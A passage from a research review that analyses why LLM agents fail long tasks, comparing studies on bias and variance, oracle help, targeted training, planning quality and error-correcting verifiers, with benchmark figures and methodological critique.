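Another way to hold the task fixed is to compare runs in which the agent happened to take more or fewer actions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this as part of a study of whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They generally took at least 30 samples per question or task and divided the error into two parts:

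error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that recurs on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance.

The coding experiments used SWE-bench, where agents fix reported software problems and unit tests check the result. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, made up of (1 − p)² in bias and p(1 − p) in variance. Variance is therefore a share p of the error, so if the agent passes a test 90% of the time, 90% of its error on that test is variance. Applied to whole tasks, error-incoherence would be 0% for the first agent in the earlier example and 50% for the second. High error-incoherence means that an agent's failures differ from one attempt to the next, not that it fails often.

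Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the number of actions or the length of the reasoning in every frontier model they measured, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Because tasks that need more actions also tend to be harder, they then split the runs of each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. The two groups had similar scores, but the longer runs had higher error-incoherence. The agent tended to fail the same unit tests each time in the shorter runs and was more likely to fail different ones in the longer runs.

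This favours general unreliability as the explanation for failures in longer runs, because a missing ability should cause the same tests to fail however many actions the agent takes. But the researchers did not set the length of the runs, and an agent may take more actions because it has already run into trouble. In that case, the erratic behaviour made the run longer, rather than the length causing the erratic behaviour.

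### Giving the same instructions over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) varied the number of turns while keeping the task the same, though they tested models in conversations, not as agents. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving maths problems into pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. The model got either the whole problem at once or one fact per turn from a simulated user.

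Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the information arrived in pieces across several messages. When Laban and colleagues put the same pieces into a single message, models kept about 95% of their original score, so little of the loss came from the rewording.

The researchers ran each instruction ten times in each format to find out whether the models had lost the ability to do the tasks or had become less reliable. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, close to the model's best performance, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting up the instructions reduced aptitude by 16% but increased unreliability by 112%. For the same instruction, the gap between good and bad runs averaged about 50 points out of 100.

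The small loss of aptitude suggests that the models could usually still do the task, which is evidence against a completely missing ability. But aptitude and unreliability are crude measures for tasks that a model either passes or fails. With ten runs, a model that succeeds eight times and a model that succeeds twice both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so a fall from 80% success to 20% would not change either number. The reported split is therefore better evidence that success remained possible than of how much the chance of success fell.

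Lowering the temperature reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from about 18 points to 3 when it had complete instructions. But when the instructions came in pieces, unreliability was still about 30 points, even with both the model and the simulated user set to a temperature of zero. Laban and colleagues explain that one different word early in a conversation can lead to larger differences later. They also found that models often proposed a full solution before they had all the facts, then relied too heavily on it as more arrived. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the others.

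One could describe this weakness as a missing ability to revise an early assumption, even though it shows up as variation between runs. A model that happens to guess right at the start, or to wait, succeeds because it has nothing to revise. Forgetting the earlier facts cannot fully explain the weakness, because when the researchers restated every fact in one final message, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini recovered only about half of the lost performance. Their earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation.

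## What happens when one ability is supplied or trained

Supplying the supposedly missing ability is a more direct test than labelling failed runs. In an oracle intervention, researchers give the agent the perfect output of one ability and measure how much success rises, so nobody has to judge from a transcript which mistake mattered. But the help may contain more information than the ability itself would have produced, and the agent may ignore or misuse it.

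### Perfect help in three small games

*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) used three games to compare the value of planning, tracking the current state and having a shorter history. In a game, software can work out the best moves at every point, but realistic tasks usually allow too many routes to the goal for that.

In ListWorld, the agent gets a list and a shorter target list, and must remove the extra items one at a time from left to right. Suppose the list is [4, 7, 9, 2], the target is [7, 2], and positions count from zero. The agent first removes the 4 at position 0, which moves the 9 from position 2 to position 1. If the agent still relies on the original list and removes the item at position 2, it deletes the 2, which it needs, and cannot put it back.

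In TreeWorld, the agent searches a tree for a node with a given number. It sees a node's children only when it asks for them, so it has to remember which branches it has not explored. In GridWorld, it crosses a square grid to a goal on a limited budget, and stepping into a hole uses up more of that budget.

The planning oracle gives the agent a small subtask for the current turn that one of the best available moves will accomplish. The state oracle summarizes the current situation, such as the agent's position on the grid. History pruning deletes the record of earlier turns and leaves only the state oracle's summary, so it works only when the state oracle is on. An agent can therefore have its full history, its full history plus the summary, or the summary alone. In each case the planning oracle can be on or off, which makes six configurations.

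The researchers ran Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters in all six. "Thinking" mode was off, but the models wrote out some reasoning before each move. Gemma 3 models and GPT-4o played ListWorld as a check.

Each oracle raised success in most cases, but the most useful one differed between games. State tracking helped most in TreeWorld, probably because the agent often has to go back to an unexplored branch. Pruning helped most in ListWorld. In GridWorld, planning helped, state tracking made little difference, and pruning lowered success, perhaps because the agent needs to know where it came from.

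Some kinds of help also had different effects depending on model size. To compare sizes fairly, the researchers gave larger models longer tasks, so that every model succeeded about 30% of the time in ListWorld and TreeWorld and about 75% in GridWorld. Planning help then helped about equally at every size, while state tracking tended to help larger models more. On average across the games, pruning helped the two smaller models and harmed the two larger ones. Larger models may be better at ignoring distractions in their history and using what is helpful. In ListWorld, pruning helped every Qwen3 and Gemma 3 model, but GPT-4o began to do worse with it.

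The results suggest that agents' main weakness depends on the kind of task and changes as models get larger. If agents lacked one ability in general, the same oracle should have helped the most on every kind of task.

The results also show how an error label can mislead. Planning help did almost nothing for Gemma 3 in ListWorld. The target list already makes it fairly clear which items to remove, so the hard part is probably finding their current positions. HORIZON counts badly chosen actions as planning errors, so its annotators might well have labeled a removal from the wrong position a planning error. A developer who followed that label would have improved planning, which hardly matters in this game.

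### High step accuracy with almost no successes

Rakhsha and colleagues also measured step accuracy, the share of moves that were among the best available. It stayed above 60% even where almost every run failed. They conclude that the main difficulty in long tasks is choosing correctly at every step, and that an agent must be almost perfect to succeed reliably. The gap between step accuracy and success was especially large in ListWorld, where a single wrong removal ruins the run.

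Compounding errors would produce this result, but an average of 60% could also come from an agent that always gets the easy moves right and the hard ones wrong. In ListWorld, for example, an agent might get the first removal right and go wrong only after the positions have shifted. The oracle results suggest that something like this happens, since help with one part of the task raised success more than help with another.

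The experiment has several limits. Its tasks are toy problems chosen to need almost no outside knowledge and only very simple actions. The Qwen3 models date from 2025 and ran without thinking mode, although thinking mode made a very large difference in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment. Rakhsha and colleagues tried it briefly, but limits on output length reduced performance. The oracles also deliver their help as text, so when a model fails to follow good advice, the advice looks less valuable than it is. Finally, the comparisons between oracles average over runs with the other oracles on and off, which could hide a pair of abilities that help only in combination.

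Gharzeddine and Saab (2026), in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a different kind of help and also found that its benefit depended on the task. They built a controller that lets an agent return from any subtask to any other, and compared it with simpler designs, including one that can only retry the current subtask or move forward. Most of their tests used GPT-4o-mini. Being able to return to any subtask raised success in the household tasks of ALFWorld, where agents often look for an object in the wrong place. In TextCraft, where the agent makes items in a mostly fixed order, it mainly added overhead. In a benchmark of financial questions, it was not enough because the agents also struggled to find good evidence and use it.

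*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, argues that the whole pipeline, rather than any single component, determines whether such tasks succeed. The experiments in this section support a weaker claim, that one component can matter a great deal on one kind of task but may matter little on another.

### Training one ability at a time

An oracle can show how much an ability would help, but a developer still has to give the model that ability. *TRACE: Capability-Targeted Agentic Training* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford system that attempts this by looking for abilities an agent lacks, building practice tasks for each one and training the agent on them.

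It begins by collecting successful and failed runs. A language model reads them and writes a list of abilities that might explain the difference. It then goes through every run and marks each ability as not needed, present or lacking. From these marks the system calculates two error rates for each ability c, one for failed runs (ER⁻) and one for successful runs (ER⁺):

ER⁻(c) = failed runs lacking c / failed runs that needed c

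ER⁺(c) = successful runs lacking c / successful runs that needed c

The contrastive gap is the difference between them, and coverage is the share of all failures in which the ability was lacking:

gap(c) = ER⁻(c) − ER⁺(c)

coverage(c) = failed runs lacking c / all failed runs

Suppose an agent fails 100 runs and succeeds in 50. Of the failed runs, 40 needed a certain ability and 24 of those lacked it, an error rate of 60%. Of the successful runs, 20 needed the ability and 3 of those lacked it, an error rate of 15%. The gap is 45 percentage points, and the coverage, which is the share of all failed runs that lacked the ability, is 24%. The system keeps an ability if its gap is at least 20 points and its coverage is at least 10%, so it would keep this one.

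Comparing failures with successes improves on reading failures alone because it filters out faults that are just as common in successful runs. But Kang and colleagues define an ability as something a run must exercise to succeed. If the labels were perfect, no successful run could lack an ability it needed, and ER⁺ would always be zero. An ER⁺ above zero means either that the labelling model made a mistake or that the run did not need the ability, so the gap between failures and successes is partly a check on the labels.

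For each ability that passes, another language model writes a program that generates practice tasks. Success on these tasks depends mainly on that one ability, and software checks the result. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to train a separate adapter for each ability. Each adapter is a set of extra weights about 5% of the size of the model, which is left unchanged. They then train a router that chooses between the adapters as the model writes.

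On the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, the system settled on four abilities.

| Ability | Example of a run that lacked it |
|---|---|
| Structured data reasoning | The agent reads the wrong cabin's price in a list of flights, so the payment keeps failing |
| Tool-calling precision | The customer wants a refund to a credit card, and the agent sends it to a gift card |
| Multi-step task completion | The customer asks for two cancellations and one change, and the agent makes one cancellation and says goodbye |
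| Precondition verification | The agent cancels a basic economy flight without checking whether the airline's policy allows it |

### How much of the gain came from one ability

Kang and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the much stronger Qwen3.6-27B, on τ²-Bench and the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They report results for the original model, a single adapter and the full system. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their results, show the single adapter's gain as a share of the full system's gain, and the net share of the original failures that the full system turned into successes.

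| Benchmark and model | Original | One ability | Full system | One ability's share of the gain | Failures removed by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32.9% | 40.3% | 48.2% | 48% | 23% |
| τ²-Bench, Qwen3.6-27B | 50.0% | 55.4% | 59.1% | 59% | 18% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.0% | 36.6% | 41.0% | 71% | 20% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-27B | 68.0% | 71.0% | 73.2% | 58% | 16% |

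One ability therefore accounted for about half to 70% of the total gain, which looks like good evidence for a few important bottlenecks. The gains persist when the models choose their words with some randomness. In three such runs on τ²-Bench, the weaker model averaged 32.1% before training and 46.1% with the full system.

The stronger model gained fewer percentage points, but it had fewer failures to fix. The full system fixed almost as large a share of the stronger model's failures as of the weaker model's, but at least three quarters of the original failures remained with either model.

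The single-ability score of 40.3% on τ²-Bench probably overstates somewhat how much training one ability helps. According to an appendix, it comes from the best single adapter, so training on the other abilities did no better. Picking the best of several results on 164 tasks also raises the chance that luck contributed.

A more serious concern is that any extra training on tasks with tools might make an agent somewhat better, whether or not it targets a missing ability. Kang and colleagues tested this by comparing their system with other training methods on similar budgets. One of them, Agent World Model, trains an agent in a broad range of artificial environments unrelated to its particular failures. It raised the weaker model to 38.4% on τ²-Bench, where it solved only three fewer tasks than the best single adapter, so most of that adapter's gain could have come from general practice. On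 SWE-bench Verified, the adapter beat the best untargeted method by a more convincing 20 tasks out of 500, but with the stronger model its lead was three tasks on each benchmark.

The researchers also described the four abilities in the agent's instructions instead of training them, using a method that repeatedly rewrote the descriptions to improve the results. This raised the weaker model's success rate on τ²-Bench from 32.9% to 39.6%, which is 44% of the full system's gain. If a model checks a policy more often when instructed to, it must already have been able to check, so some of the failures that the labelling model attributed to a missing ability were failures to use an ability the agent had.

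The benefit of combining abilities also depended on the method. When the researchers trained one adapter on practice tasks for all four abilities, the success rate was 40.9%, one task more than with the best single ability. It reached 48.2% only when they used separate adapters with a router. The four kinds of practice may interfere with one another when they share an adapter, or the full system may benefit from having several times as many extra weights. A useful control would be to train four adapters on general practice tasks and route between them.

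### Whether a few abilities drive most errors

Kang and colleagues conclude from their coverage figures that a few missing abilities cause most errors. Structured data reasoning had the highest coverage, followed closely by multi-step task completion. In ten repeated analyses, the system selected tool-calling precision eight times and the other three of the four abilities every time. It selected other candidates, such as numerical reasoning and stopping early, much less often.

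The selection rule makes this conclusion easier to reach than it should be. The system keeps an ability only if it is lacking in at least 10% of failures. If thirty unrelated faults each caused 3% of failures, none would pass, and the system could find an important ability only by grouping several under a broader name. The labelling model writes its own list of abilities, so nothing prevents it from choosing broad ones.

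The label "multi-step task completion" could reflect general unreliability rather than a specific missing ability. In the published description, which is fairly specific, the agent finishes the first part of a request and then stops. But an agent that makes occasional mistakes on everything will also finish some parts of a long request and not others, and a labelling model could easily attribute those failures to the same missing ability. Long requests also give an agent more chances to fail, so this ability would appear to be missing in many failures even if the agent were equally unreliable at every kind of step.

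The repeated analyses do not settle the matter either, because they keep the list of abilities fixed and repeat only the labelling. Their agreement shows that the labels are stable, but another analyst might have drawn up a different list. The coverage figures also overlap, because one failed run can involve several missing abilities. Two abilities that each cover 40% of failures might together cover anywhere from 40% to 80%.

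The training results are better evidence, and they are mixed. If the four abilities caused most failures and training had fully supplied them, most failures should have disappeared, yet only 23% did. The abilities may still be important, since training may have supplied them only in part. But the experiment didn't demonstrate the claim that they cause most errors.

The system identified two narrower missing abilities on ToolSandbox, another benchmark of tool use. One is fixing whatever blocks an action and then trying again. When a user asked the agent to turn on the wifi and the request failed because the phone was in low battery mode, the agent reported the problem and gave up instead of turning off low battery mode and retrying. The other is working with dates. The agent guessed the day from a raw timestamp although it had a tool that converts timestamps. Both faults are specific enough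 for a developer to train against and then test. Training on both raised the average score from 0.41 to 0.56 out of 1, but the number of perfect runs rose only from 19 to 26 out of 129.

If training adds a general ability, the agent should also do better on benchmarks it did not train for. When the agent trained on τ²-Bench was tested on ToolSandbox without further training, its average score rose to 0.48. This gain was about half as large as the gain from training on ToolSandbox directly, but the agent had only one more perfect run than the original model. So some of what it learned carried over, though apparently not enough to complete many more tasks.

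### Better plans and what agents do with them

Analysts blame poor planning most often, so it matters how much agents would benefit from better plans. *Agent Planning Benchmark* measures planning separately from execution. In each of its 4,209 cases, a model writes either a complete plan in advance or the next steps of a task already under way, and a judging model marks the answer as correct or incorrect. An agent that scores well on planning but still fails its tasks probably has trouble carrying out its plans.

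All 12 models did worse at writing complete plans than at choosing the next steps. GPT-4o got 20% of the complete plans right and 58% of the next steps, while GPT-5 got 75% and 77%. A complete plan has many steps, and one wrong step can spoil it. Some failures labeled "planning error" may therefore come from mistakes that compound within the plan.

The researchers then tested whether better plans produce better results. Three models each drafted plans for 200 tasks from ToolSandbox and 200 from τ²-bench. Gemini 3 Pro criticised each draft without revealing the answer, the model that wrote it revised the plan, and the same harness carried out both versions. The execution score, shown here out of 100, is average similarity to a correct run for ToolSandbox and average reward for τ²-bench.

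| Tasks and model | Correct plans, draft → revised | Execution score, draft → revised |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 61.5% → 84.5% | 79.2 → 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.5% → 88.0% | 79.1 → 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5% → 92.0% | 86.0 → 89.4 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 56 → 63 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 58 → 61 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 62 → 69 |

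Better plans improved the results in all six rows, but by much less than the plans improved. On τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly doubled its share of correct plans, but its execution score rose by only 7 points. If each task earns either full reward or none, the model failed 31% of tasks with its revised plans, although only 16.5% of those plans were wrong. So in at least 14.5% of all tasks, it had a correct plan and still failed.

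Agents can succeed without a correct plan. Using its first-draft plans, the model succeeded on 62% of the tasks, but the judge rated only 43% of the plans correct, so the model succeeded on at least 19% of the tasks with a plan the judge had rejected. An agent can depart from a bad plan once it sees the results of its actions.

These figures may understate the value of planning if the revised plans were worse than their scores indicated. The critic used the same error categories as the scoring, so a model could raise its score by fixing only the errors in those categories. All three models are also much weaker than the best current ones, and a newer agent might carry out its plans more successfully.

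Whether reviewing a plan helps also depends on the kind of planning. When InternVL3.5-241B reviewed its own work using a list of common errors, the share of its complete plans that were correct rose from 22% to 51%. The same review lowered the share of its next steps that were correct from 79% to 72%, because the model sometimes abandoned a good choice.

### Perfect information for coding agents

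Researchers have come closest to oracle interventions on realistic work in software repair. Each task in the SWE-bench family comes from a real project, so researchers know how the developers fixed the problem and can give an agent part of the answer.

*ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of information given to agents. The edit location identifies the lines the developers changed. The execution context shows which functions call one another on the way to the error. API usage lists the function calls that the fix needs. A reproduction test fails until the agent has fixed the problem, and regression tests check that it has not broken anything else. The researchers supplied these separately and in combination, ran each condition with only one kind of information three times, and told the agents to trust the information fully.

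Every kind of information raised the success rates of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and of the older GPT-4o on the benchmark where it was tested. Reproduction tests helped most and regression tests least. On the two newer benchmarks, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-bench-Pro, execution context and API usage came next, ahead of the edit location. The order was much more stable than in *LUMINA*, although all of these tasks involve the same kind of work.

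The value of reproduction tests is hard to interpret because the researchers supplied the same tests that the benchmark uses for scoring. From these, an agent can see exactly what the scorer will accept, including details that the original problem report may have left out and that skill at writing tests could not fully recover. Li and colleagues recognise this problem, so they also had a stronger model find each kind of information itself and pass it to a weaker one. The order of usefulness stayed the same, which suggests that writing a good test is a valuable ability even when the agent isn't given the scoring tests.

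In *Beyond Localization*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three code-repair systems the exact files and lines that developers had changed, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. All three solved more tasks, but each still solved fewer than half, although finding the right place in the code had looked like the main bottleneck to many designers of such systems. More attempts and more context recovered some of the rest. To check whether the context helped only by making the prompt longer, the researchers compared useful context with the same amount of filler and with evidence from a different problem in the same project. The useful context did better in most cases.

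Supplying correct information can even appear to harm an agent's performance. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested an agent running Gemini 3 Pro on crashes in the Linux operating system. When the agent was told which files the developers had modified, the share of crashes it stopped fell from 75.0% to 69.4%, while the share of its patches equivalent to the developers' own fix rose from 15.3% to 17.2%. The researchers attribute this to the agent less often suppressing a crash without repairing the underlying fault. Whether the help was useful depends on which result counts as success, but even with the right files, most of the agent's patches were not equivalent to the developers' fix.

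Long-term memory has had less direct testing. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) comes fairly close to a direct test by giving coding agents the most relevant summaries from a pool of earlier context, as a perfect memory might. With these summaries, the share of tasks solved rose from 22.6% to 23.9% for GPT-5.3 Codex and from 19.7% to 22.1% for MiniMax 2.7. These gains are small for an ability that Hendrycks and colleagues call perhaps the most significant bottleneck. However, each task is a separate repair, so the benchmark doesn't test memory over a job that lasts for weeks.

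*ReproBAIT* (2026) tests the newest frontier models by asking agents to rebuild AI tools for biology from published descriptions. Giving agents a full paper instead of only its abstract raised their average score on one tool from 84.5% to 92.2%. It made almost no difference on a second tool, probably because the agents already did well with the abstract alone, and results on a third varied too much to tell whether it helped.

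The researchers moved three models from a simple common harness to more elaborate ones, and only one model's score changed much. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. Kimi K3, working from the full paper, fell from 71.9% to zero in Claude Code, probably because of problems with its tool calls. This is the clearest single bottleneck in any of these experiments, since removing it would restore almost everything the model had lost. Kimi K3 could do most of the work in the simpler harness, so the problem was in how the model and the new harness worked together.

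## Whether noticing and correcting errors is the missing ability

Both explanations of agent failure can be right if agents make errors in every kind of step and lack the ability to notice and correct them. A developer would then not have to improve planning, tool use and memory one by one, because an agent with this ability could recover from mistakes of any kind.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs of agents that repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, they conclude that agents fail long tasks mainly because they rarely catch or reverse an early mistake. They think reliability depends less on lowering the error rate than on correcting the first error before it compounds.

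### How much correction could lengthen a task

Ord's half-life curve, in which every error ruins the task, can also be written as S(t) = e^(−λt). Here λ is the constant rate of errors per minute of human working time, and the half-life h is ln(2)/λ.

Now suppose the agent catches and repairs each error with probability r. Only the remaining share, 1 − r, does lasting harm, so the hazard falls to (1 − r)λ:

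S(t) = e^(−(1 − r)λt)

new half-life = h / (1 − r)

At r = 0.9 the half-life is ten times as long, and at r = 0.99 it is a hundred times as long. On a task of fixed length, the chance of success rises from S to S^(1 − r). At r = 0.9, a 50% chance of success becomes 93%, and a 10% chance becomes 79%.

To repair an error, an agent must notice it and fix it, so r is the product of two probabilities. An agent that notices 70% of its errors and fixes 70% of those has an r of 0.49, which roughly doubles the half-life. The gain also depends on how much the agent already repairs. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.9 makes the half-life seven times as long, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 triples it.

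Correcting errors has no special advantage over avoiding them in this formula, since an agent that made a tenth as many errors would also have ten times the half-life. Correction is attractive because one mechanism might deal with many kinds of error.

The formula assumes that the agent can reverse the damage. If 20% of errors are permanent, r cannot exceed 0.8, and even perfect checking lengthens the half-life only fivefold. The formula also assumes that checking adds no errors. If checks and repairs introduce lasting errors at a rate a, the hazard becomes (1 − r)λ + a. With r = 0.9 and a equal to a tenth of λ, the half-life grows fivefold instead of tenfold. If a is greater than rλ, the agent would do better without checking.

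### Evidence that agents had and did not use

The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated provide the most detailed record of missed corrections. For each run, the annotator looked for the origin error, anything later that contradicted it, and the agents' response.

The agents had plenty of time to correct themselves. In the 88 runs from the Who&When dataset, the median origin error occurred 18% of the way through, and the final failure came a median of two thirds of the run later. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), a message or observation contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the run failed. In 32 of those 68, the contradicting evidence was already there when the agent made the error. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 60 (88%), they didn't use it, either never mentioning it (41 runs) or acknowledging it and carrying on as before (19 runs).

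An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). In 17 of these, the flag came from the agent at fault or its orchestrator. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an orchestrator noticed that the agents were looping and changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, and the loop then returned in another form.

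Undoing the agent's work often would not have helped either. The annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the origin error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. To recover from such a fault, an agent has to go back and also work out what was wrong.

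In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, the origin error came before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. A checker that looked only at the decisive step could therefore miss the source of that assumption. The two steps were the same in 40 runs, and the origin came later in 11. In most of those 11, the human-marked step was a real error, but the agents corrected it and a later error made the run fail.

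Someone who reads only failed runs will miss most such corrections. Suppose an agent makes one serious error in each of 100 runs and repairs 80 of those errors. The 20 failed runs contain no successful repair, so someone who read only those would conclude that the agent never recovers. Wang and colleagues' figures therefore show how correction fails, but cannot be used to estimate r.

The figures also depend on Claude's annotations, which no human has checked yet. The runs come from datasets published in 2025, so the agents are well behind current ones. The content-filter crash also cut many of the Magentic-One runs short. Claude judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, but nobody has tested this by rerunning the agents with such a reviewer.

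### Recovery after a first mistake

Rahman and colleagues included successful runs, so they could measure recovery. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each run that had one, and the researchers counted a recovery if the agent still completed the task. Agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs with a wrong step. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged the mistake, according to language models that judged its reasoning. Agents that did notice usually did so because the environment had returned an error message. They caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven.

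If r were 0.305, raising it to 0.9 would lengthen the half-life about sevenfold. The true r is probably higher than 0.305, since an agent can repair its first mistake and then fail because of another.

The overall figure combines software-engineering and terminal tasks, which had very different results. Software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Terminal agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software-engineering agents can learn from tests whether their code is wrong and whether a repair worked, while terminal tasks provide less feedback of this kind.

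Other explanations are possible. The terminal tasks may have been harder to finish whether or not the agent made a mistake. When an agent passes the tests without ever noticing its mistake, the mistake may not have mattered much. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and on differences between domains directional, because those findings rest on smaller samples.

Their data also show a limit to what correcting single errors could achieve. About 43% of the failed runs had no turning point and failed gradually through several weak decisions. A checker looking for one wrong step in such a run would have nothing definite to find.

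Even when a run has a decisive error, the agent may have little time to correct it. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed terminal runs from seven models and three harnesses, with people checking and finalising the labels. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point of no return at about step 12, and the first visible sign of failure at about step 16. An agent that waits for an error message will often react too late. However, the annotators identified the point of no return in hindsight, as the step after which they saw no successful recovery, so a better agent might still have rescued some of these runs.

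Some agent failures give no explicit sign that anything is wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) locates decisive steps by restarting a coding agent from different points in 60 failed runs and measuring how often it then succeeds. The median decisive step came 27% of the way through the run. In 24 of the 60 runs, no explicit sign of failure appeared after the agent first edited the code. In those runs, the agent usually submitted a patch that did not solve the problem, and to recover it would have had to recognise that the patch was wrong without any outside signal.

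### Adding a checker

The most direct way to test the value of correction is to add a checker and measure the gain. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this for deep research agents, which answer difficult questions by searching the web and reading files. Its checking system, DeepVerifier, summarises the agent's run, compares it with a list of common failures, and writes up to three narrow questions about the weakest points, such as whether a source contains a particular claim. A second agent looks up the answers, and a judge then scores the original answer from 1 to 4. If the score is 1 or 2, the first agent tries again with feedback, for up to ten rounds.

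*PreFlect* moves the check to before the agent acts. A reviewer checks the agent's plan for three common errors, which the researchers extracted from successful and failed runs on other datasets, and revises the plan if it finds one. The agent can also ask for a new plan partway through. In one run, the agent spent 14 steps looking for a website that no longer existed and then planned to download an image from an archived copy. The reviewer flagged that the agent's tool could not retrieve images, so the agent read the archived page's source code instead and found the answer there.

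Both projects used the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. Their harnesses differ, so GPT-4.1 has a different starting score in each.

| Added step | Model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier with feedback (Wan and colleagues) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52% | 60% at best |
| Verifier with feedback (Wan and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 30% | 33% at best |
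| Review of plans before acting (*PreFlect*) | GPT-4.1 | 46% | 58% |
| Review of plans before acting (*PreFlect*) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 59% |

These gains are useful but far smaller than r = 0.9 would give. If the recovery formula held, the verifier would have had the same effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet as repairing about 22% of the errors that previously ruined its runs. For GPT-4.1, the figure would be about 8% with the verifier and 30% with the review of plans.

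A separate test of DeepVerifier on GAIA's web questions helps explain the small gains. DeepVerifier rejected 71% of the wrong answers, and 75% of the answers it rejected were wrong. With its overall accuracy of 76%, these figures imply that it also rejected about a fifth of the right answers. It caught wrong answers on about a third of all the questions, but feedback raised the agent's accuracy on the web questions by at most 12 percentage points. So the agent often either failed to fix an answer after learning that it was wrong or gave up a right one.

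More rounds did not solve this problem. Accuracy on the full set of questions peaked around the fourth round, because the agent soon ran out of wrong answers it could fix, while the verifier kept rejecting some right ones. In the formula, *a* represents this effect.

PreFlect's advantage seems to come more from its list of planning errors than from checking early. Reflexion and Self-Refine, two older methods that review what the agent has already done, each raised GPT-4.1's score from 46.1% to 49.7%. Without its list, PreFlect still reviewed plans in advance but reached only 50.3%.

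A checker can also help just by making the agent do something different. *TraceGraph* (2026) describes a test on software repairs in which three models received a note when a run reached a state resembling earlier dead ends. Across 616 such cases, the note raised the success rate from 40.4% to 42.9%. Raising the temperature instead, without a note, gave 43.5%. In any experiment where a checker triggers another attempt, the new attempt may succeed by luck even if the feedback is useless.

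Rahman and colleagues used a checker to choose between finished runs instead of repairing them. They trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to label each step of a run as correct or incorrect. When Scout picked the best of several runs for each task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. This method works only if at least one run succeeds and the developer can start each run afresh. Discarding a run would not undo a payment the agent had made during it, for example.

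### Returning to an earlier state

Undoing an error also takes skill. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this skill separately from noticing errors, using agents that operate ordinary desktop programs. They began with a successful run whose actions gave the same result on every replay. They stopped a replay partway through, let an agent put the computer into a wrong state, and had it try to return to the state where the replay had stopped. Then they replayed the rest of the original actions. If these completed the task and the screen matched the original run, the agent had restored the earlier state, including anything the screen did not show.

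Agents that carried on with the task rarely returned to the earlier state, and EvoCUA-32B, a model trained for computer use, returned to it less than 1% of the time. When the researchers told agents to go back and showed them the target, success rose by about 18 percentage points on average. General-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved most. Bang and colleagues conclude that the agents have some ability to recover but do not use it unprompted. Their test is strict, though, because an agent could repair its mistake another way and finish the task without recreating the earlier state.

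Better recovery led to only small gains on whole tasks. Different versions of the recovery step raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 0.8 to 4.9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 70.3% to 71.8%, a difference that chance could explain. The two models that were worst at recovering did slightly worse with the added step, and EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Bang and colleagues found that a repair can introduce a new error when an agent restores the wrong state and then acts as if it had succeeded. One agent tried to scroll through a font menu after a terminal window had replaced it on the screen.

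Training can make an undo function more useful. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) trains agents to rewind in simple games and simulated environments. Within a single attempt, rewinding raised the trained agents' success by 1.3 points in ALFWorld and by 10.9 in Sokoban, a puzzle in which one bad push can trap a box permanently. The same function helped agents without this training in some environments and hurt them in others.

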